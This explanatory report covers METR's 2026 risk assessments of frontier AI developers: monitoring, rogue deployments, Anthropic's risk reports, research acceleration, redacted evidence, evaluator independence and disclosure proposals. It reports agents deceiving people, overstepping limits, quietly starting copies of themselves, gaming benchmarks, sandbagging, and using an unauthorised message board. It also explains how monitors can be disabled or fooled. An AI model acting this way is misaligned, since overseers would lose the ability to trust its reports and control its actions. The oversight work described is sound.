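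Monitoring also supplies evidence about the other two parts of the argument, agents' motives and abilities. Much of what METR knows about agents' motives comes from incidents that somebody detected. If a monitor misses a type of misbehaviour, assessors will underestimate how often agents attempt it as well as how often they succeed. If it misses sandbagging, assessors may also underestimate the agents' abilities. A single gap in monitoring can therefore weaken all three parts of the argument at once, although they seem independent.

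A monitor's catch rate alone doesn't establish that a company's agents lack the opportunity to cause harm. Suppose the monitor covers 90% of the agents' runs and catches 80% of the harmful attempts in them, and staff act on 75% of those catches in time. The company stops 54% of all attempts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75). Catching every attempt in the covered runs would raise this only to about 68%, because some runs would still go unwatched and some responses would come too late. The number of harmful attempts that succeed also depends on how much the company uses its agents, which an outsider testing a single model can't measure.

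### Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026

METR first applied this approach in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used the models. METR's main concern was a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

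METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

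| Question | Main findings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents did significant engineering work, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth | Companies' information on internal use, six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public information |
| Motive | Agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, or to seem to have completed them | Incidents, cheating in METR's tests, incentives in training, companies' own attempts to provoke misbehaviour |
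| Opportunity | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled | Information on models' architecture and companies' monitoring, tests without written reasoning, a trial inside Anthropic |

The open-ended challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also treated the absence of some signs as evidence. For example, if agents had been able to do much more than the tests suggested, METR could have expected to see signs of it in their work. The strength of this kind of evidence depends on whether anyone would have noticed the signs.

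METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed agents' motives. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The motive it found was mostly to finish a task or appear to have finished it. That motive could be enough for a minimal rogue deployment, since an agent struggling with a task might start extra copies of itself and not mention them. It gives less reason to expect agents to defend a large deployment against the company's efforts to stop it.

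METR's confidence about opportunity depended heavily on agents needing to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and this has since become less reliable. Outside testers have also found new weaknesses in two companies' internal monitoring, according to METR's list of updates.

The reassuring part of the conclusion assumes that the company is already investigating. Unless something makes the company suspicious, such as an alarm from a monitor, a report from an employee or an unexplained bill for computing, the agents' inability to survive an investigation offers little protection. The conclusion about shutting down a rogue deployment also assumes that the company would treat it as a high priority. METR's finding therefore shows more about what an alerted company could do than about how quickly it would notice a problem.

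METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development, and says its access allowed it to drop caveats that earlier projects had needed. The assessment covers only four developers over two months. By July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board for days. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so they don't clearly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but the scale of their cooperation shows how quickly an assessment of early 2026 could become outdated.

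### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An assessor can also start from a company's own argument and check whether the evidence supports it. METR has done this for several reports in which Anthropic explains how much risk it thinks its models pose. The reviews, read in order, also show how the risk changed over the year.

In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work, having had access to the unredacted text. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in places. PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, reports that METR agreed the risk was low. METR disagreed with Anthropic about, among other things, whether the model's awareness of tests had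 weakened the assessment of its alignment and whether some misbehaviour had gone undetected.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks from automated research. If AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors, AI abilities may grow faster than people can test them. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how staff used the model, which METR thought was of little use for judging the overall level of risk. The survey's sample and wording were problems, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

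Anthropic had also relied on unpublished internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right not to publish it.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic also revised its assessment of certain chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The absence of alarms during that period can't be used as evidence of low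 risk, because the classifiers could not have flagged anything in the traffic they didn't cover.

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October and the section on automated research in November. In the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for accelerated research.

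The disagreement was partly about how Anthropic had described a borderline result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, while the private version's central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

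Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how easily it could be wrong. Nobody could have discovered this from the public report alone. The case also shows that it is hard to tie a safety policy to a single number, because a measurement error of a few per cent could put the company on either side of it.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not accept that its July models had crossed the threshold.

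Reviewing a company's argument has limits even when the reviewer sees private material, because the company chooses the structure of the argument and most of the evidence. METR said of its first such review, in October 2025, that its review practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was pleased that Anthropic had disclosed so many of its own mistakes in August, but only on the assumption that it had not left out the worst ones.

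### Measuring the acceleration of research

Alongside the November review, METR published its own assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that increase was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

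METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

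The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

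METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if progress had doubled, then without AI it would have been only about 20% faster than before. AI's share is the least certain part of the estimate, since nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without its own models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. METR thought other causes unrelated to AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

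The measured acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not to messier, less defined work. AI also could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon, and METR found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

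Data on unreleased models made it much harder to argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue this. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An evaluator who saw each model only at its release could therefore have missed the change.

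Faster progress also shortens the time for which a monitoring result remains valid. Suppose a company has shown that its monitor works for its current agents and for any that six months of progress at the current rate would produce. If the rate of progress doubles, the same result covers only three months. The company would have to test its monitoring twice as often to keep the same assurance, or build in a larger margin.

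### Redacted evidence

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

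Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. Publishing details of how a company sped up its research would help its competitors do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was studying. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

The redactions prevent readers from checking METR's arithmetic and from weighing the evidence themselves. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Chan and Huamani also report disagreements within METR's team. Other experts might have weighed the same evidence differently. They can examine the public benchmark analysis, which is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, but they have to decide how much to trust METR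 on the rest.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. The inference is reasonable, since METR said it relied mostly on the redacted material, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can test it.

Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had raised the underlying problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a clear claim and an agreed way to test it, but companies rarely make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to seize control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but models may have learned to game them in training. She thinks people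 can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements.

By that standard, METR's November assessment is expert testimony rather than an audit. Such testimony is still useful, especially when the expert had no financial reason to reach the conclusion.

### Whether METR is independent

As in its other work with AI companies, METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment but had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses conflicts that it can't remove.

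In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR a more permanent position inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

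Anthropic presents this arrangement as a way to be accountable for its decisions when it can't publish all the evidence. It says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition. Its operational independence is more debatable, because it can't assess Anthropic's internal models without Anthropic's cooperation.

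Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would usually have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

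The last objection was directed at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor after an unwelcome finding because the supervisor's authority comes from the state, whereas Anthropic's commitment is voluntary.

METR's later work provides some evidence against the charge that social ties determine its conclusions. In its November findings, published in the month Anthropic planned to go public, METR wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" at the company. METR had also rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report. But a less friendly assessor might still have found worse problems, and METR's criticism doesn't answer the objections about staffing and authority. Two and a half full-time people had to rely on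 a company with far more staff for their data and, in part, for an explanation of what the data meant.

Access alone may not be enough either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests also matter. Redaction makes the tests especially hard to repeat. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. A second team with access comparable to METR's could at least check METR's conclusions without making the evidence public.

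### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

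The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone for mishandling confidential information, even when the recipient is a safety evaluator. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, they may share less than the company has officially agreed to share. An evaluator would have trouble detecting this, because an employee who is holding back can look much like one who has nothing more to say.

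### Voluntary access and required disclosure

METR has proposed ways to make outside knowledge of AI risks depend less on individual agreements. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* describes one proposal, under which developers would share more about their training processes and the abilities of their models, including unreleased ones. Developers could give the most sensitive information to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of making it public.

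These options could address part of the redaction problem. Anthropic was concerned that publication would help competitors. Disclosing the information confidentially to a government body would avoid this if the body could keep it secret. More people could then judge whether the withheld evidence supported METR's estimate, though the public would still have to trust their judgement.

In its March 2025 comments on the US government's AI plans, METR also advised officials to prepare for legal requirements. It recommended that they consider requiring companies to report training runs and deployments above a certain scale. The government might also require outside oversight of companies' safety plans above some level of scale, and stronger security above some level of capability. METR recommended measuring how far the leading US developers had automated their research, and later did this at Anthropic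 with the company's consent.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR focused more on incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to METR's summary, Chris Painter's written testimony to the Senate on 30 September covered the attack, patterns in agents' behaviour across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents. Industry-wide patterns are hard to establish through voluntary access because each company decides which incidents to share.

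Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, propose a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony, which could work with outside experts such as METR. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent, and that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine it.

Such a body could ask the questions that OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation, and a company could not end its access by withdrawing consent. It would still need people who understand the systems, most of whom have ties to the companies, and its legal powers would not let it recover information that nobody recorded.

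METR acknowledges that disclosure duties might encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. A company that has to report every serious incident it detects can reduce its reports by monitoring less. Regulators could limit this by also requiring companies to report what share of their agents' runs they monitor and how they measured the catch rate, so that a low number of reported incidents would not count in a company's favour by itself.
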